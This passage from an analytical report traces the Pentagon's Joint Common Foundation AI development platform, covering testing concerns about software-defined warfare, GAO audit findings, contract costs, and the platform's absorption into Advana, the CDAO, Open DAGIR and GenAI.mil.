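Schmidt and Guertin (2026) made the most detailed case for caution in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, written with John Robert. Schmidt and Guertin had each led the Pentagon office that independently tests whether weapons work in realistic conditions. They supported software-defined warfare and cited Mulchandani's work on it, but argued that the department could now field software faster than it could test it. Connected systems make this worse because a fault in one can spread to others. A shared platform reduces the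 number of connections programmers have to build, but testers still have to check how the systems behave together, and the number of possible pairs rises from 45 among ten systems to 4,950 among a hundred.

Mulchandani and Shanahan had anticipated part of this problem. They proposed testing in simulations and using a method from Netflix, deliberately shutting down parts of a system to see whether the rest would recover. But they admitted that the simulation platforms this required were still "much more of a pipe dream than reality". Schmidt and Guertin showed how difficult such platforms are to build. Developers of a simulator for the F-35 fighter had to abandon their first design, and the simulator was ready only after manufacturers had built more than 1,000 of the aircraft.

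Schmidt and Guertin recommended more testing within DevSecOps and limited trial releases that the department could quickly withdraw. They also wanted a strong independent testing office, but the department had sharply cut the one it had. They argued that thorough testing can speed up adoption, because troops hesitate to use equipment they do not trust. Mulchandani measured success by adoption, so he had good reason to agree.

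Mulchandani had already said in October 2020 that if he could not explain, understand and test a system, he could not secure it or deploy it effectively (Tonthat, 2020, *Leaders Discuss Artificial Intelligence for National Security*). This fits awkwardly with what he had told VentureBeat in May, that AI was powerful because it found answers people would not think of, as programs had done in the board game Go. Such answers can be valuable, but they are also the hardest to explain and check.

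His solution was to start with decision support, in which software helps a person decide, and move towards autonomy later. One early product was an assistant for officers who coordinate artillery and air support. These officers might have 10 to 15 chat windows moving at once, so the software condensed the messages and highlighted the important ones. In July 2020 he said many JAIC products would go into weapons systems, but none were "right now" going to be autonomous weapons, according to VentureBeat's *The Pentagon's AI director talks killer robots, facial recognition, and China*. The department's directive on autonomy in weapons still applied.

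Keeping a person in charge reduces the danger but does not remove it. If the assistant leaves out a message giving the position of friendly troops, the officer may approve a strike that he would otherwise have stopped. In 2020 Mulchandani considered predictive maintenance and much of image recognition mature, but he told Tadjdeh there were "still very brittle algorithms in certain areas", meaning ones that fail when conditions change. He named video from unusual sensors, security and reliability among the unsolved problems.

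He and Shanahan were less consistent about how far commercial software practices apply to the military. In their article, they called the industry's best practices "directly transferrable" to the department, but in the CSIS paper they conceded that many of the concepts might not have perfect military equivalents. The second position is more convincing, because a cloud company can replace a failed server with an identical one, and its customers may never notice, but a ship whose communications are jammed has to fight with the software it already has. Mulchandani and Shanahan proposed giving such equipment enough autonomy to keep working alone and having it exchange data when the connection returned. That makes it even more important to test the software before the ship leaves port.

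## Did the shared platform succeed, and what came after it?

The JCF attracted few users in its first months. Less than two years after the JCF launched, the Defense Department had merged its main parts into Advana, the department's data and analytics platform. Advana had far more users, so the idea of a shared platform did better than the JCF did.

### Who used the JCF

When Groen announced the launch in March 2021, he told Breaking Defense that customers from across the services were already using the JCF. The JAIC had surveyed users around the department the month before and planned to update the platform in response. Federal News Network reported that several services had signed up and that Groen compared the JCF to a "lending library", where one service could borrow another's training data for its own algorithm. According to Defense Daily's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center’s Common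 Development Platform Reaches IOC*, he also said several development efforts were already under way, but he named no projects. In late 2021 Mulchandani said that all the services were developing on the JCF.

The only public count comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. JAIC officials told GAO that the JCF had 100 individual users and seven projects in July 2021, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO's February 2022 report on AI for weapon systems. Seven projects are enough for every service to have one, so Mulchandani's statement could be true even if there was very little activity.

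The department's first AI inventory listed 685 projects in April 2021, so the JCF had about 1% of the department's projects. The real share was probably lower, since the inventory left out classified projects and those that components paid for from their operating budgets. But the platform had been open for only four months, and many of the teams already had somewhere else to work.

The JAIC's own projects are a fairer test. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2022 Budget Estimates* (2021), published two months after the launch, includes the JAIC's plan to do 90% of the development and testing for its mission initiatives on the JCF by fiscal year 2021, which ended that September. The JAIC had been building roughly 32 products in September 2020. Even if all seven projects on the JCF belonged to the JAIC, they would be little more than a fifth of that number. The two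 counts may define a project differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The JAIC could tell its own teams where to work, so the low number suggests that the platform was not ready for most of them.

The JAIC also planned to reach full operational capability in fiscal year 2022. It later told auditors that it had no estimated date, and blamed the pandemic and budget and contracting problems, including JEDI's cancellation. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2023 Budget Estimates* (2022) still repeated the 2022 target that April, in the same words as the year before, most likely because nobody had updated the text.

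### What the auditors found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a separate report published in March 2022, surveyed 39 organisations that helped oversee or manage the department's AI work. Twelve named the JCF as one of their most important joint activities with the JAIC. That is a respectable number for a new platform, but it measures interest among officials and is weak evidence of how many engineers were using it. The JAIC was still relying on word of mouth to publicise the JCF while it prepared a communication plan.

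The auditors also found that the department had no way to track the JCF's progress against milestones. Officials had planned to finish a roadmap by August 2021 but had still not finished it in November. GAO recommended a plan with requirements and milestones for building the platform and bringing users onto it, and the department agreed. The missing roadmap is surprising in an office that Mulchandani had reorganised like a software company, because software companies usually track sign-ups and active use closely. The JAIC was still developing its performance measures three years after it opened.

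Nobody had to use the JCF. JAIC officials told GAO they wanted to attract users with simple, widely available tools and did not want to stifle work the services had already begun. The Army had started its own AI platform, Coeus, before the JCF and intended to link the two later. The Air Force had its own platform for gathering, cleaning and managing data. This approach fitted Mulchandani's view that the department did not need one monolithic system. It also meant the JCF had to offer something teams could not get more easily from their own services.

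Shared data could have been that attraction, but the JAIC was slow to get the authority it needed. The department's inspector general recommended in June 2020 that the JAIC develop ways to share data, and officials said in July 2021 that they had closed or resolved the recommendations on AI governance. But the deputy secretary of defense did not authorise the JAIC's director to find, access, share and reuse data and models from across the department until September 2021, six months after the JCF opened.

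Secrecy was another obstacle. The JCF opened with only unclassified capabilities, and the JAIC did not expect it to handle classified information until 2023. All four defence intelligence organisations that answered the survey said classification or data-sharing policies hindered their work with the JAIC and the rest of the department. These organisations had some of the department's longest-running AI projects, including work on Project Maven, so the JCF had no access to experienced teams whose data and models would have helped others.

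### What the department spent

The department committed $58.4 million of a possible $103.8 million to Deloitte's order for the JCF, according to HigherGov's *HC104718D2005-HC102820F2000*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts. The order ended on 16 November 2022, although its options could have extended it to August 2024. It had run for 27 of a possible 48 months, or 56% of the time, and the department had committed the same share of the money, so the unused $45.4 million mostly reflects the 21 months that the department did not buy.

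Deloitte's average hourly charge rose from $113 in 2021, when it invoiced $20.9 million for about 184,000 hours, to $196 in 2022, when it invoiced $31.5 million for about 160,000 hours. More senior or specialised staff could account for the increase, but HigherGov gives no explanation.

The lower total makes the JCF easier to justify than its full price did. If each project would otherwise have spent $12.5 million on its own environment, as the Air Force's Chaillan estimated for DevSecOps, the $58.4 million would have paid for itself with five projects. If each would have spent $1 million, the JCF would have needed 59 projects. It had seven in July 2021. A team trying out a basic new platform would probably have spent far less than $12.5 million on its own, so unless use grew a great deal after July 2021, the JCF probably did not pay for itself. The department may have saved some of its value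 by moving parts of it to Advana.

### The end of the JAIC and the JCF

On 1 June 2022, the JAIC ceased to exist as a separate office. The CDAO, the Pentagon's new office for data and AI, absorbed it along with the Defense Digital Service and the team behind Advana, according to Breaking Defense's *Say goodbye to JAIC and DDS*. The original plan was apparently to keep the offices intact, each with its own leader, under a new chief, but the department instead spread their staff across the new organisation. In April 2022 the department had named Craig Martell, a former executive at the ride-hailing company Lyft, to head the CDAO. Martell (2024), in *Statement for the Record*, also listed the department's chief data officer among the organisations the CDAO brought together.

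The new office's purpose was close to what Mulchandani had asked for. A senior defence official said it would create a "tech stack", a set of connected layers of technology, that would let the department integrate data, software and AI. Greg Little, who came from Advana, took charge of enterprise capabilities. The JAIC's research budget fell from $148.4 million in fiscal year 2022 to zero in 2023, but the Defense Information Systems Agency attributed this to the move to the CDAO, so the drop does not show that the department stopped paying for the work.

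The CDAO now had two shared platforms, and it merged the smaller, the JCF, into the larger, Advana. In January 2023 officials told GAO that they had finished moving key areas of the JCF and had improved how new customers joined. In September 2025 the CDAO confirmed in a memo that the department had discontinued support for the JCF and developed alternatives to meet the same needs, which individual users and various programs had tested and adopted. The department has published no exact closing date, but the JCF probably stopped being a separate product around the end of 2022, since Deloitte's order ended that November and the merger was complete by January.

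GAO then marked its recommendation on bringing users to the JCF as implemented, even though the platform no longer existed. The auditors accepted that the department had a roadmap for the replacement and a way to track its adoption. Their decision is evidence that the need for such a platform outlasted the JCF, but it does not mean the JCF met that need.

### Why Advana grew

Advana, short for "Advancing Analytics", grew out of the department's financial management. A JAIC official told GAO that at least 20,000 staff in 42 organisations were using it in October 2021. That was 200 times as many users as the JCF had three months earlier. Advana passed 72,000 users in 2023 and reached 100,000 by mid-2024.

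These figures exaggerate the difference, because an Advana user might only open a chart of spending or equipment, while most JCF users were probably building and testing software. Large organisations have many more people who read reports than people who train models. A better comparison would count the AI projects on each platform, but the department has not published one.

Even so, Advana already contained data that people needed for their ordinary work, an advantage that would have helped the JCF too. A new Advana user could find something useful on the first day. Somebody who joined the JCF with an idea for a model would usually have had to find the data, get permission to use them and clean them first. Advana's growth supports Mulchandani's earlier claim that data were the department's most valuable property.

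Advana also had firmer support from the department's leaders. In May 2021, two months after the JCF's launch, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks made Advana the single authoritative platform for data management and analytics for the department's top officials, with all components supplying data. Anyone who wanted to use another platform needed approval from both the department's chief data officer and their own component's. The JCF never had a similar order. The JAIC itself chose Advana for the tool that would track the department's AI projects.

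Advana had both the data and the order, so their effects are hard to separate. The order was only five months old when the JAIC official gave the figure of 20,000, so many of those people had probably joined before it. That suggests the data mattered first and the order helped Advana spread further. There is less reason to think Advana had better tools for building AI, because the CDAO would then have had little need to move parts of the JCF into it.

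### Open DAGIR and GenAI.mil

The department still had to work out how to run a shared platform, even a popular one. In 2024 the CDAO paused development on Advana and introduced Open DAGIR, a plan for the government to keep ownership of its data while several companies supplied compatible software. The CDAO's *Advana Industry Day* slides described the office's role as providing a foundation for the whole department that allowed "decentralized execution" by others. Mulchandani and Shanahan had proposed a similar approach in "Software-Defined Warfare".

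The CDAO then lost many of its staff in 2025, including almost all of the Defense Digital Service. In August the department realigned the office and told the under secretary for research and engineering to update its charter, according to GAO. A shared platform needs people to maintain it and a stable owner that other teams can trust, so this instability gave teams a reason not to depend on one.

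In December 2025 the department nevertheless launched GenAI.mil, its most ambitious attempt yet to give everyone the same AI tools. It offers military and civilian staff commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told them to begin using it. Google had withdrawn from Project Maven in 2018, so its participation gives some support to Mulchandani's claim that relations with the technology industry were better than they looked, although a chatbot for office work does not raise all the objections that analyzing drone footage did.

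GenAI.mil also shows that a shared platform can be useful without the department's data. A general chatbot can summarise a document or draft a computer program without first being trained on military records. Users benefit immediately from the tool itself, as Advana's users did from its data. When the JCF opened, it offered neither tools nor data in a finished form. Leaders can order people to try a platform, but people will probably return only if it saves them work.

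GenAI.mil replaces part of what the JCF was meant to provide and leaves the hardest data work to be done. A general chatbot could help a mechanic understand a maintenance manual, but predicting when a particular helicopter's engine will fail, as one of the JAIC's early projects tried to do, still requires somebody to obtain that engine's records and test the predictions against real failures.

### Would AI make a separate AI office unnecessary?

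Mulchandani adopted Shanahan's forecast that AI would eventually become an ordinary part of every team's work, and that the military would then have no more need for a separate AI organisation than for a "Department of Electricity".

The department replaced the JAIC with a larger central office that had a wider remit, so the JAIC's disappearance did not fulfil the forecast. The 2025 realignment does not prove the forecast right either, because an office can lose people and standing even if the rest of the organisation has not learned to do its job.

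The comparison with electricity also supports Mulchandani's case for shared infrastructure more than it supports the forecast. Most organisations can do without an electricity department because somebody else runs the power stations, maintains the grid and makes sure every socket works the same way. For military AI, the equivalent is a dependable supply of computing power, approved software and usable data. If every team is going to use AI without its own specialists, the organisation that supplies these things becomes more important.

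So far the forecast is closer to true for users than for suppliers. With GenAI.mil, an officer can use AI without joining an AI project or asking an AI office to build anything. But somebody still has to choose the models, secure them, connect them to the department's data and pay the companies.

The department also has not settled who is responsible for what. In March 2022 GAO recommended guidance defining the roles of the services and other organisations in working together on AI. The CDAO issued a charter in November 2024 but not the directive that was supposed to follow it. In August 2026 officials were still coordinating changes to both documents and expected to finish by April 2027. The JAIC faced the same problem in 2018, when it had to coordinate projects it did not control.

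### The same advice in 2025

In 2025 a commission at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published recommendations on software-defined warfare. Like Mulchandani and Shanahan, it called for data that the whole department could use, software that worked with other systems, more use of commercial products and better digital infrastructure for testing. Advana already had 100,000 users by then, so the commission evidently did not think a popular data platform had solved the problem.

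This suggests that practice had changed less than the department's strategies and new offices implied. The evidence is only moderate, because the commission shared Mulchandani and Shanahan's central idea and was likely to reach similar conclusions. Experts may also repeat good advice while an organisation is slowly following it. The unfinished directive is firmer evidence of delay, since the department agreed in 2022 that it needed one.
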